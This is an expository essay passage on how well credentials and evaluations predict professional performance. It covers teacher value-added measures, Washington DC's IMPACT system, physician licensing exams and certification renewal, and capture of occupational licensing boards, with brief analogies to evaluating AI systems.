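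Teachers with the same credential differed far more from one another than groups with different credentials differed on average. Kane and colleagues estimated that the best quarter of elementary math teachers raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Among the Teaching Fellows, college grades and college selectivity were weak predictors of who would teach well.

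The result suggests that a year or two of extra training adds little for people who have already passed some other selection. It does not show that anyone can teach, because the city still chose whom to hire, and fewer than 15 percent of applicants to the Teaching Fellows program became Fellows.

### Value added and its noise

To compare teachers fairly, the researchers predicted each student's score from the previous year's scores, family poverty, absences and other characteristics, including those of the student's classmates and school. A teacher's *value added* is the average amount by which her students score above or below these predictions. A teacher can therefore have high value added even if most of her students score below average.

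One class is a small sample, though. A few students may be ill on the day of the test, or one disruptive child may hold back the rest. In the New York data, the results of elementary math classes had a standard deviation of 0.21 after these adjustments, but the part that persisted from one class to the next had a standard deviation of only 0.13. Since variances add, the noise had a standard deviation of √(0.21² − 0.13²), or about 0.165, which is larger than the real differences between teachers.

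Suppose Ms. Adams adds 0.13 every year, which makes her better than about 84 percent of her colleagues, while Ms. Brown is exactly average. If bad luck lowers Ms. Adams's result by 0.10 and good luck raises Ms. Brown's by the same amount, Ms. Adams scores 0.03 and Ms. Brown scores 0.10. If the noise follows a normal curve, Ms. Brown will score higher in about 29 percent of years. Averaging three years of results reduces the chance of this mistake to about 17 percent.

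The same arithmetic applies when a district tries to identify the worst quarter of its teachers. After one year, about 45 percent of the teachers it picks do not belong in that quarter, and about one in six is better than average. After three years, about a third of its picks are still wrong.

A single year's results are still informative. On these figures, about 38 percent of their variation reflects lasting differences between teachers. If a teacher's class beats its predictions by 0.20, the best guess is that her later classes will beat theirs by about 0.08. That is more than twice the largest gap between certified teachers and any other group, so in this sense early classroom results predict later ones better than a certificate does.

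More years of data do not help if the predictions are wrong in the same direction each time. A principal might always give one teacher the children whose parents help most with homework, and that teacher's value-added score would be too high every year. Kane and colleagues could not assign students to teachers at random, so they could not completely rule this out. They also warned that attaching higher stakes to the scores could lead teachers to narrow what they taught, or to cheat.

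### Lower the barrier, then decide on tenure

Two of the three researchers had already co-written a policy proposal based on such findings, *Identifying Effective Teachers Using Performance on the Job* (Gordon, Kane and Staiger, 2006). It recommended making it easier to enter teaching and harder for the least effective teachers to get tenure, which protects against dismissal. The Hamilton Project's policy brief (2006) on the proposal reported that districts commonly awarded tenure after two or three years regardless of performance.

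If a certificate barely predicts how well someone will teach, a district that requires one turns away good teachers for almost no benefit. After two years of classroom results, the district knows much more about its new teachers, and dismissing them becomes harder after that. The drawback is that some children spend a year with a bad teacher while the district finds out. A school may accept that, but few hospitals would try out surgeons this way.

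### IMPACT in Washington

Washington, DC, put a demanding version of these ideas into practice. Its school system introduced IMPACT in the 2009–10 school year, under its chancellor, Michelle Rhee. Every teacher received an annual score from 100 to 400, and the score had the following consequences in the first three years:

| Score | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 175 | Ineffective | Immediate dismissal |
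| 175–249 | Minimally effective | Dismissal unless the next rating is higher |
| 250–349 | Effective | Normal pay |
| 350 or more | Highly effective | Bonus of up to $25,000, and a permanent raise after a second such rating |

Test results counted for less in IMPACT than the public argument about it might suggest. The district could calculate individual value added for only about 17 percent of general-education teachers, based on the grade and subject they taught, and it made up half of those teachers' scores. For everyone else, classroom observations made up three-quarters of the score. A teacher typically had five observations a year, three by a school administrator and two by an expert teacher from outside the school.

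Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, studied the effect of the dismissal threat with a regression discontinuity design. Teachers with scores of 249 and 250 are almost equally good, but only the one with 249 faces dismissal. If many more teachers leave just below the line than just above it, the threat is the likely reason. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

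next year's outcome = *a* × *T* + *f*(score) + controls

Here *T* is 1 if the teacher's score was below 250 and 0 otherwise. The function *f* accounts for the tendency of higher-scoring teachers to do better anyway, and *a* is the jump at the 250 cutoff.

After the first year's ratings, Dee and Wyckoff found no statistically significant jump in departures or performance. After the second year's ratings, the threat raised voluntary departures by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 20 percent. The threatened teachers who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the next year than they otherwise would have, or 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores. That gain would move a teacher from about the 10th percentile to the 15th.

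The rules were the same in both years, but the district first dismissed teachers for a second "minimally effective" rating in the summer of 2011. Dee and Wyckoff think this made the threat of dismissal credible. The timing fits their explanation, although two years is limited evidence.

The gains do not seem to come from principals inflating ratings to save threatened teachers' jobs. They also appeared in value added, which principals do not control, and the outside observers' scores rose about as much as the principals' did. It is harder to tell whether individual teachers improved or whether those who expected to improve were more likely to stay, but the distinction makes little difference to students.

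Teachers who scored just above 350, and could earn a permanent raise by repeating their score, also did better the next year, by about 0.24 standard deviations. This result is less certain because it shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers looked only at teachers close to the cutoff.

The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews education research, found in its *WWC Review of the Report "Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance"* (2014) that the working paper did not meet its standards. The paper lacked information reviewers needed about missing teachers and about how similar the two groups were at the start. The review covered only the working paper. The journal version, *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), has the same headline figures.

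A bigger limitation is that everyone in the comparison worked under IMPACT, so the design can isolate the effect of a threat on teachers near the cutoff, but not the effect of the whole system on the city's children. Some descriptive figures are encouraging. The district dismissed an average of 3.8 percent of teachers a year for low ratings, and teachers who left in 2011 had averaged 255 points, while their replacements averaged 281 in their first year. Washington also had a good supply of applicants and had just raised teachers' pay substantially.

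*Learning from teacher evaluations that work* (Blazar, 2025) reassessed IMPACT in its 17th year. In the early years, the district immediately dismissed close to 4 percent of Black teachers in their first four years of teaching, compared with 1 percent of white ones. The threat of dismissal led to large improvements among white novices and somewhat smaller ones among Black veterans, but Black novices did not respond. Blazar suggests that people try harder when they expect to succeed. He considers the racial gap in ratings inequitable, partly because other research finds that Black teachers benefit students to an unusual degree. If he is right, the scores may have missed some of what made those teachers good. He still thinks other districts should learn from Washington if they are willing to revise the incentives as it did.

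### The national reforms

The Obama administration promoted similar systems across the country. It offered states $4.35 billion in competitive grants, and it excused them from some penalties under an earlier education law if they agreed to reform how they evaluated teachers. Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, D.C., did so. Most of the new systems combined annual ratings by principals with some measure of students' progress.

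Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, tested whether evaluation reforms benefited students. States began the reforms at different times, so they could compare changes in reforming states with changes elsewhere, much as Anderson and colleagues did for midwives. Bleiberg and colleagues found no average gain. Their estimates rule out gains of 0.017 standard deviations or more in test scores, and of 1.2 percentage points or more in high school graduation or college enrollment.

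The working-paper version, by Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023), also repeats the analysis with methods that avoid comparing late adopters with early ones, and with a national test that teachers have little reason to coach students for because it has no consequences for schools. It also controls for changes to tenure, union rules and school funding. None of these checks altered the result. The estimates for the fifth year after a reform are less precise and rule out only gains above about 0.04, so the study could have missed a slow improvement in the workforce.

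Even a successful reform might have had only a small effect. Bleiberg and colleagues cite a simulation in which students' scores rise by 0.025 standard deviations when districts replace the lowest-scoring quarter of first- and second-year teachers with average beginners. Their own study was precise enough to detect an average gain of that size, but they found none. Either the simulation overestimated the gain or states did not dismiss and replace teachers as simulated.

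Bleiberg and colleagues, citing *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour, 2017), report that principals and other evaluators rated fewer than 1 percent of teachers unsatisfactory. Washington dismissed a larger share of its teachers than that every year. Elsewhere, dismissals for poor performance were rare, and where states paid bonuses, these were often a few hundred dollars and went to most teachers. Principals might avoid giving a low rating because they would have to defend it, keep working with the teacher and perhaps find a replacement during a shortage.

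Bleiberg and colleagues offer five broader explanations:

- Teachers' unions and others opposed the reforms, and some states complied only on paper.
- Washington can pay states to change their laws, but thousands of districts decide what happens in schools.
- Principals had too little time and expertise to observe every teacher properly.
- The early successes came from unusual places, with strong mayors and plenty of applicants.
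- Teachers' jobs became less secure without any increase in pay.

These five do not include noisy measurement, a common objection to value added. Dee and Wyckoff cite a simulation by the economist Jesse Rothstein in which dismissal policies work less well when the measures are noisier and salaries do not rise much. Noise could therefore have weakened a reform that used its ratings. But states that required more reliable measures, for example by combining test scores with several observations, did no better than the others, as one would expect if nearly every teacher passed anyway.

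The average may also hide successes. The Hechinger Report, describing an early version of the study, counted about six states where the reforms worked very well and another six where scores fell. With 44 states, chance alone would produce some of each. Bleiberg and colleagues also looked separately at two states and four districts that the National Council on Teacher Quality had named as models, including Washington, Dallas and Tennessee. Scores there rose by about 0.09 standard deviations in math and 0.07 in English. But the council had picked these places partly because their results were improving, so the comparison was biased in their favor.

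In *Were Teacher Evaluation Reforms a Net Positive or Net Negative*, Kraft, a co-author of the national study, resisted the conclusion that the reforms had done harm. He pointed out that California never adopted them statewide and did not pull ahead of other states. But he thought the rushed introduction had probably made it harder for some districts to try a better version, at least for a while. The reforms were also expensive; Bleiberg and colleagues estimated that teacher evaluation cost roughly $2 billion a year.

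### When checking results changed teaching

The national study is strong evidence against the reforms as states carried them out, but much weaker evidence against the 2006 proposal, because hardly any state used classroom results to decide which teachers kept their jobs. Washington did, and its teachers responded only once dismissals were actually happening.

The consequences of an evaluation do not have to be punitive, though. In Cincinnati, experienced teachers and principals observed their colleagues and gave them detailed feedback, with mostly informal consequences. Dee and Wyckoff report that students of evaluated teachers later gained about 0.10 standard deviations more than students of other teachers, and Bleiberg and colleagues add that the gains were in math but not in English. An evaluation can apparently help if it tells teachers something new about their work that they can act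 on, which a "satisfactory" rating from a hurried principal seldom does.

A large consequence is also not enough when people do not know how to improve their results. In a randomized trial in Nashville, middle-school math teachers could earn up to $15,000 if their students' scores rose enough, but their students did no better. Washington's teachers faced larger stakes, but they also had coaches and a published description of good teaching, and most of their score depended on what they did in the classroom. Elsewhere, money alone did not make up for the lack of these things. The Gates Foundation's program to improve evaluation in three large districts and four charter-school organizations cost $575 million, and student achievement was largely unchanged after five years.

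Noise would be less of a problem when checking an AI system's outputs, because the system can complete more tasks in a day than a teacher has students in a career. But a company checking its own model would have at least as much reason as a school principal to give a satisfactory rating, because a bad rating could mean withdrawing a product that earns money.

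## Physicians: entry exams and renewals

In New York City, a teaching certificate barely predicted how much a teacher's students would learn. Physicians' exam scores are more informative, since patients of high scorers die a little less often. There is less evidence that physicians give better care when they have to renew a credential.

American physicians usually hold two credentials, a license and a board certification. To get a license, most must pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). A specialty board, such as the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), then certifies those who finish specialty training and pass another exam. The law does not require certification, but many hospitals do. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2024), the umbrella organization for 24 such boards, cites a 2018 survey in which 71 percent of respondents said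 their hospital required it. States generally renew a license without a new exam, so most research on renewal concerns certification.

### Licensing scores and deaths in hospital

In *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2023), Norcini, Grabovsky and colleagues linked the USMLE scores of 1,765 Pennsylvania physicians to 196,881 hospitalizations for heart failure, heart attack, stroke, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease between 2017 and 2019. Each standard deviation increase in a physician's score was associated with 5.5 percent lower odds that a patient would die in the hospital, after controlling for patient, physician and hospital characteristics. The same increase was associated with 1.3 percent shorter stays, a difference the researchers thought too small to matter in practice.

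Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the same data with a model that groups patients by physician and physicians by hospital. In simplified form, they estimated:

ln(odds of death) = *b* × score + controls + physician effect + hospital effect

The controls included the patient's diagnosis, age and other illnesses, and how many such patients the physician and the hospital treated. The physician and hospital effects allow for differences that the controls miss. The coefficient *b* was −0.06, and since e^−0.06 is about 0.94, each standard deviation lowers the odds of death by about 6 percent. In this sample 2.7 percent of patients died, so that is roughly one fewer death per 650 patients. Abulela and colleagues also estimated that differences between physicians account for 5 percent of the variation in the likelihood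 of death, and differences between hospitals for 12 percent.

Staff of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, took part in both studies. Examinees' fees paid for the first study, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a critique on a medical blog. USMLE's *New Study* (2023), the exam program's announcement, presented the result as further support for the exam's role in licensing.

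The blog also complains that outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, because nobody else has every physician's scores. Although the study was about hospital care, it left out physicians who called themselves hospitalists, meaning specialists in treating hospital patients. It also left out patients who moved between hospitals, and it did not explain its choice of controls. The blog's main objection is that the study attributed each patient's outcome to one doctor, when a stroke patient may also depend on a neurologist, a radiologist and whoever is on duty at night.

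The reanalysis partly answers the complaint about controls, because *b* stayed between −0.06 and −0.08 as the researchers added more controls. But two of its four authors had also worked on the original study, so it is not really an outside replication. The attribution problem may be less damaging than the blog suggests. If hospital records name the wrong doctor more or less at random, some of the good doctors' results are credited to bad doctors and vice versa, so the study will understate the difference between them.

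It is harder to rule out that high scorers' patients do better because of where those doctors train and work. Residency programs, which provide years of supervised practice after medical school, use USMLE scores to choose among applicants, so a high score can lead to better training, a better job and more capable colleagues, any of which could help patients.

### Exam scores against supervisors' ratings

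*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study, covering 6,898 hospitalists who finished residency between 2016 and 2018. Each had a score on ABIM's certification exam and "milestone" ratings from the end of residency, which grade a trainee's knowledge and other competencies. The researchers tested how well each measure predicted the outcomes of 455,120 hospitalizations of Medicare patients (median age 79). They adjusted for differences between hospitals so that high scorers would not look better merely because they worked at better hospitals.

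| Patient outcome | High rather than low overall rating | Top rather than bottom quarter on exam |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 2.7% higher (−5.2% to +10.6%), not significant | 8.0% lower (−13.0% to −3.1%) |
| Readmission within 7 days | No significant difference | 9.3% lower (−13.0% to −5.7%) |
| Death within 30 days | No significant difference | 3.5% lower (−6.7% to −0.4%) |
| Readmission within 30 days | No significant difference | No significant difference |
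| Length of stay | No significant difference | No significant difference |

About 3.5 percent of patients died within seven days, so an 8 percent reduction means roughly one fewer death for every 360 hospitalizations. High scorers also consulted other specialists 2.4 percent more often. Perhaps they recognized sooner that they needed help, as the licensed midwives seem to have done.

The exam clearly predicted early deaths better than the ratings did. The margin of error for the ratings is wide, but it excludes a reduction as large as 8 percent. Ratings of medical knowledge alone predicted early deaths no better than the overall ratings.

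The study does not show that an exam can replace a supervised trial period, because every physician in it had completed a residency and may have learned there much of what the exam tested. It casts doubt only on the ratings that supervisors gave at the end of residency. Supervisors in different programs may have different standards, whereas all the physicians took an exam from the same board. Supervisors may also hesitate to give a low rating to someone they have worked with for three years, much as school principals did. A trial period that measured patients' outcomes, or used the same trained raters everywhere, might predict much better. Another limitation is that Gray works for ABIM, which has an interest in showing that its exam is useful.

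### Physicians who failed

Every physician in these studies had a license, so the studies have no data on how patients would fare under people whom the licensing exam kept out. Abulela and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it probably makes the link between scores and deaths look weaker than it is. They also conclude that their results support using the exam for licensing decisions, but they did not examine any particular pass mark. A difference in patient deaths between high and low scorers shows that scores are informative, but whether a pass mark saves lives also depends on who treats patients in place of the people who fail.

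If the relationship in the Pennsylvania data continues below the pass mark, the patients of a candidate who scores two standard deviations below the average licensed physician would have about 13 percent higher odds of dying than average. At a death rate of 2.7 percent, that means about three more deaths per 1,000 patients. If the state refuses her a license and an average physician sees those 1,000 patients just as promptly, the refusal prevents about three deaths. But if she would have been the only doctor in a rural county, delays in care could easily cause more than three deaths.

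Every state now licenses physicians, so researchers can't settle the question by comparing places with and without a license, as the midwife study did.

### Lifelong and expiring certificates

The specialty boards originally certified physicians for life. By 1995 all of them had adopted plans for periodic renewal, partly because medical knowledge was growing quickly and physicians' knowledge seemed to decline after training. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) ended lifelong certification in 1990. Internists certified after that had to pass another exam every ten years, under a program later called Maintenance of Certification, but those with older certificates could keep them for life.

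*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray et al., 2014) compared 956 internists who first earned certificates in 1991, and had to renew them in 2001, with 974 who had earned lifelong certificates in 1989. The main outcome was hospitalization for conditions that good outpatient care can often keep under control. Among the first group's Medicare patients, the annual rate rose from 37.9 per 1,000 before the renewal to 61.8 afterward, while among the second group's it rose from 37.0 to 61.4. After adjustment, the difference between the two increases was 0.1 per 1,000, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.9. The study therefore rules out a reduction of more than about 3 percent in these hospitalizations.

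The study did find that annual costs per patient grew by $167 less in the group that had to renew, or 2.5 percent of the average cost. The saving would be worthwhile if patients were no worse off, and ABMS attributes it mostly to more efficient testing and management of patients. But preventable hospitalizations are only one measure of quality. In an interview, *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), the researchers said their results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality. The study also covers only a first renewal, ten years after certification, when most physicians have had less time to fall behind than they will have had by age 60.

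In the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues published a smaller study, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*. They compared 71 internists who held time-limited certificates with 34 who held lifelong ones. These internists cared for 68,213 patients at four veterans' hospitals. The study found no significant difference between the two groups on any of ten measures, such as cancer screening, blood pressure control and the use of aspirin after a heart attack.

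For some of these measures, the study could have missed a large difference. The odds that a patient took aspirin after a heart attack could have been anywhere from 42 percent lower to 68 percent higher in the group with expiring certificates. The researchers also adjusted for years since certification, but the year of certification largely determines which kind of certificate an internist has. With only 105 physicians, it is hard to separate the effect of renewal from the effect of experience.

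Later research looks more favorable to renewal, mainly because it compares physicians who renewed with those who did not. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status*, a 2018 study that ABIM funded, followed 1,260 internists certified in 1991. Twenty years later, 786 had kept up their certification and 474 had not. Patients of the internists who kept it up were more likely to get recommended tests. For example, 72.0 percent had mammograms on schedule, compared with 67.8 percent in the other group. But these internists had chosen whether to renew, and those who keep up with the board's paperwork may also be more careful about scheduling tests. The 2014 studies are better evidence of what a renewal requirement does, because they compared groups of physicians whose renewal rules depended on when they had first qualified.

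Since 2022, ABIM has offered an alternative to the ten-year exam. Physicians answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months, learn immediately whether they were right, and pass or fail after five years. The newest study examines this option, using data on more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospitalizations. ABIM (2025) reports that seven-day mortality was 8 percent lower among patients of hospitalists who scored in the top quarter than among patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations.

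These hospitalizations took place in the two years before the physicians started answering the questions, so the program cannot have caused the difference in deaths. The result shows that a renewal test can identify physicians whose patients do worse, which would be valuable if the board or a hospital acted on the results.

Hospitals often do little when a physician's certificate lapses. One survey that ABMS cites found that 82 percent of hospitals let surgeons and other specialists keep their privileges after their certificates expired. In the 2018 survey, only 40 percent of respondents said their hospital required physicians to take part in renewal. Many physicians have therefore had less to fear from a lapsed certificate than Washington's teachers had from a low rating.

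Physicians have also been unenthusiastic about renewal. In a 2016 survey of more than 4,500 physicians, 24 percent thought the renewal activities were relevant to their patients, and 14 percent thought they were worth the time and effort. According to ABMS (2025), all the boards have now replaced the single renewal exam with shorter or more frequent assessments, partly in response to such complaints. Nearly all the research on whether renewal works predates this change.

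### How physicians change over a career

Drift in physicians' performance is easier to find than a remedy for it. *Continuing Certification Helps Doctors Stay Up to Date* (2023), an ABMS fact sheet in favor of renewal, reports, citing a 2005 review, that patient mortality rises by 0.5 percent for each year since the physician graduated. If that rate were constant, it would take about 16 years to add 8 percent, the mortality gap between the top and bottom exam quarters in the 2024 hospitalist study. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different physicians and patients, but it suggests that the advantage of a high entry score would wear off slowly.

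*Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* describes a US study in which patients of older doctors died more often than patients of younger doctors in the same hospital, except when the doctors had high caseloads. Surgeons' results tend to improve with practice and then level off. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* describes a study of thyroid operations in which some complications were more common when the surgeon had more than 20 years of experience.

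It is hard to tell why older physicians sometimes do worse, because many things change at once. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* points out that a physician's memory may decline with age, training fades, and standards of care change. Meanwhile, the physician gains experience and often specializes. The right response depends on which of these matters most. Questions about new guidelines could help a physician whose knowledge is out of date but would do little for one whose memory is failing.

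In *Medical knowledge decline*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people forget what they don't use. They studied 3,139 physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but have less training than physicians. All had passed their certification exam in 2013 and answered renewal questions in 2019 and 2020. The researchers sorted each person's medical knowledge by how often they would use it in their specialty. Someone in neurosurgery, for example, uses knowledge of the nervous system every day and knowledge of psychiatry only occasionally.

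In the areas the physicians used most, 14 percent fell from proficient to not proficient, while 28 percent moved the other way. In the areas they used least, 23 percent fell and 23 percent rose. Because "proficient" meant scoring in the top 60 percent, the study can show how physicians' standing changed relative to others but not how much the whole group forgot. Still, the pattern suggests that a broad renewal exam may exaggerate the danger to a specialist's usual patients, because physicians seem to decline most in the areas where they practice least. That decline becomes dangerous when a specialist doesn't realize that someone else should handle an unusual case.

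Physicians cannot always detect such gaps themselves. The ABMS review cites research in which physicians' assessments of their own skill were only weakly related to outside assessments, and the weakest performers thought they were above average. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on courses that physicians choose themselves. The boards benefit from that argument, but a test with prompt feedback at least shows physicians which answers they got wrong.

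Standards can also change while a physician's knowledge stays the same. A 2021 study in the same review found that when guidelines began advising against routine opioids for back pain, physicians with high scores on ABIM's renewal exam were less likely to prescribe them than those with low scores. The exam seems to have identified physicians who kept up, although it may not have caused them to keep up.

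### Why the scores predict

Physicians' exam scores probably remain informative for years because they reflect general ability and long training, which mostly persist. *The Impact of Internal Medicine Clerkship Characteristics* describes data on 21,280 medical students in which results on two earlier exams accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in scores on a later part of the USMLE. An earlier study by Norcini found that foreign-trained physicians' scores on US licensing exams predicted their patients' mortality about a decade later.

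The scores also predict some behavior that the exams do not directly test. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* reports that physicians who did badly on postgraduate exams were more likely to face sanctions later. American internists with higher certification scores were less likely to face discipline from state boards. Knowing more about kidney disease seems unlikely to prevent misconduct, so the exams may also measure diligence or the ability to cope with pressure.

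The Sheriff of Sodium suspects that organic chemistry grades might predict patients' outcomes about as well as USMLE scores do. If so, the exam deserves less credit for good care, but it could still be a useful signal, since people who master organic chemistry tend to have lasting habits and abilities. An AI system may score well without those habits and abilities, so separate evidence is needed that its score predicts good care.

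## Dental boards and pollution auditors: how oversight is captured

The organizations that study physicians' exams often also run them. Members of a licensing board can have a more direct conflict of interest, because they often compete with the people they regulate. In North Carolina, dentists on the state's dental board drove cheaper competitors out of teeth whitening by sending them letters.

### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

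The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners licenses the state's dentists. Six of its eight members are practicing dentists elected by other dentists. Hygienists elect a seventh member, and the governor appoints a consumer as the eighth. State law gives public officials no way to remove an elected member. The Supreme Court's 2015 opinion in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (full text on FindLaw) describes the board's conduct.

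Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute earned substantial fees from whitening. By 2003, non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned any danger to customers. The board put one of its dentists in charge of an investigation, and its hygienist and consumer members did not take part.

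The board had little direct power over people without a license. It could ask a court to stop them, as any resident could, or adopt a rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed. Instead, starting in 2006, it sent at least 47 letters on its official letterhead to whitening businesses and manufacturers. Many ordered the recipient to stop practicing dentistry and warned that practicing without a license was a crime, though state law did not say that whitening teeth counted as dentistry. In 2007 the board also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against whitening, and it suggested that malls evict whitening kiosks. The non-dentists stopped offering the service. In effect, dentists had widened the scope of their license without approval from anyone outside the profession.

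In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, charged the board with unfair competition. The board argued that it was protecting the public, but the FTC found plenty of evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The FTC then ordered the board to stop sending the letters and to tell the recipients that they could ask a state court to rule on their rights. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2013.

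The Supreme Court had to decide only whether antitrust law applied to the board. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Court had held that federal antitrust law does not restrain a state acting as a sovereign, and the board claimed this immunity as a state agency. Private businesses that a state gives power to share its immunity only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what they do. In February 2015 the justices ruled, by six to three, that a state board also needs active supervision to be immune if a "controlling number" of its decision-makers work in the occupation it regulates. The dental board lost because it did not claim to have been actively supervised.

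Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, set some minimum requirements for supervision. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must be able to veto or change it, and may not work in the market in question. The supervisor must also actually decide, since an unused power to intervene does not count. Kennedy was concerned that professionals can confuse their ethical standards with their financial interests without noticing, but he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

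The ruling still allows professionals to run a board. As Pagliero explains in *Occupational Licensing in the EU*, a state can change who sits on the board, supervise it directly, or let it operate without immunity from antitrust suits.

### Who controls the boards

North Carolina's arrangement is typical. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), Vanderbilt University law professor Allensworth surveyed the state laws behind all 1,790 occupational licensing boards in the United States and found that 1,515 of them, or 85 percent, must by law have a majority of members licensed by the board itself. Some boards license several occupations, such as dentists and hygienists, but license holders from a single occupation have a majority on about 69 percent of all boards.

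These figures may understate how much control professionals have in practice. Allensworth also read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that seats for members of the public often stayed empty. Maine's board for radiologic technologists should have had four license holders among its nine members, but five seats stayed vacant for a long time, leaving three license holders among four members. New Jersey's court reporting board, which should have had six members, sometimes made decisions with only two present, both court reporters. In South Carolina, the public's representative on the dental board could not vote on licensing exams. Allensworth could read only the minutes that boards had posted online, so these examples do not show how common the problem is.

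A majority of license holders on a board gives a profession the power to serve itself, but does not prove that the profession uses that power. Allensworth's *The Licensing Racket* (2025) describes boards that are strict about who may enter an occupation and lenient toward members who do bad work. *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, a Vanderbilt Law School article about the book, describes self-regulation as a "grand bargain" in which professions get independence and public trust in return for policing themselves, and lists poor enforcement among the risks.

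Money explains boards' strictness toward applicants more easily than their leniency toward colleagues. Rejecting an applicant and revoking a colleague's license both remove a competitor, so a board that cared only about its members' incomes might be harsh in both cases. Marginal Revolution's *The Licensing Racket* (2025), a review of the book, blames professional identity and culture as well as self-interest, which fits the pattern better. Board members can easily imagine being a colleague who faces ruin over a mistake, but they may never meet that colleague's future patients. Principals were similarly reluctant to fail teachers they worked with. A rule against financial conflicts of interest would not remove this sympathy.

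The same boards also decide whether new technology needs their license. In Marketplace's interview *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth recalls a case she saw before the board that then licensed alarm installers in Tennessee. A programmer was selling schools and hospitals software that recognized the faces of people they wanted to keep out, such as known sex offenders. The board decided that this was close enough to installing an alarm that he needed a license. He said that getting one would have taken months, while competitors caught up, and that the decision effectively ended his business.

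Software that identifies sex offenders can accuse the wrong person, so a state might have a good reason to examine it. But the state would presumably not test how often the software makes that mistake before issuing a license to install alarms. In other cases, it is often harder to tell whether a board is protecting the public or its members. For example, when Utah's medical board objected to an AI system that renews prescriptions, it could point to a real danger to patients, but physicians also stood to lose work.

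### What bar exams reveal about boards

Pagliero (2011), in *What is the objective of professional licensing?*, tried to infer licensing boards' aims from the difficulty of their exams. He used data on newly qualified American lawyers, who usually have to pass a state bar exam. A hard exam can raise lawyers' pay by making them better or by making them scarce, so high pay alone does not show who benefits from the exam. A board that wants to help the public should stop raising the standard once the loss of lawyers outweighs the gain in quality, while one that wants to raise lawyers' incomes would go further.

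As a simplified example, suppose that 1,000 equally skilled people in a state want to be lawyers. If all of them practice, they earn no more than they would in other jobs. For each person the board keeps out, each practicing lawyer earns an extra $100 a year. The public and the lawyers together are best off if all 1,000 practice. But the lawyers as a group gain most if only 500 do, because each then earns an extra $50,000 a year, or $25 million in total.

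Most boards presumably care about both. If a board gives the lawyers' gain a weight of *w* and everyone's combined welfare a weight of 1 − *w*, it will admit this many lawyers:

*N* = 1,000 / (1 + *w*)

With *w* = 0 the board admits everyone, and with *w* = 1 it admits 500. A researcher who saw 588 lawyers practicing, and knew how lawyers' pay changed with the number practicing, could infer a weight of 0.7. Each of those lawyers would be earning about $41,000 extra.

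Pagliero's estimate for the actual bar exams was also 0.7. It was not statistically different from 1, so the data are consistent with boards that cared only about lawyers' pay. The method comes from research on companies' power to raise prices and has the same weakness, which is that the results depend on the model. If a board sincerely overestimates the harm that bad lawyers do, it will set too hard an exam, and its mistake will look like greed in the results.

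*The Impact of Potential Labor Supply on Licensing Exam Difficulty* (Pagliero, 2013) examined whether boards make the exam harder when more people want to take it. Pagliero compared states' passing scores rather than their pass rates, because a pass rate can also fall when candidates are weaker. He could compare 37 states because nearly all states use the same national multiple-choice test as part of their exam, with scores adjusted to mean the same thing everywhere, and many also put their essay grades on that scale. He calculated that 79 percent of a typical group of candidates would pass under Alabama's standard and 39 percent under California's.

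He then related each state's passing score to the number and quality of its candidates in the previous year, using state and year effects like those in the midwife study. When the number of candidates doubled, the exam became about 8 percent harder. As a result, the number of new lawyers grew only about half as much as it would have under a fixed standard.

This does not prove that the boards were captured. A state with plenty of candidates loses less by rejecting one, so even a board that cared only about the public might become choosier. States also seldom change their passing scores, so the changes provide limited evidence. But boards usually say that the exam exists only to keep out unqualified people, and the number of other candidates doesn't affect whether a person is qualified.

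*Examining the California Cut Score*, a study that uses disciplinary statistics from 48 jurisdictions, found no sign that higher passing scores on the bar exam better protected clients from misconduct. It also found that high passing scores increased racial disparities among new lawyers. However, the disciplinary statistics could miss a real benefit to clients if the authorities overlook most bad work.

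### The case for expert boards

The best defense of boards like North Carolina's is that few other people know enough to do the job. The American Dental Association (2014), the American Medical Association and other professional groups filed a brief supporting the dental board. In his dissent, Justice Alito pointed out that practitioners had sat on medical and dental boards since states first created them. He wrote that a dental board made up of accountants would be less likely to put dentists' interests first but would also know little about dentistry.

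Alito thought the majority's test for capture was crude. He asked whether a "controlling number" meant a majority or just a group that usually got its way, and whether a dentist who stopped practicing while on the board still counted as active in the market. An agency can also fall under an industry's influence when nobody from that industry sits on it, and critics had accused the FTC itself of this.

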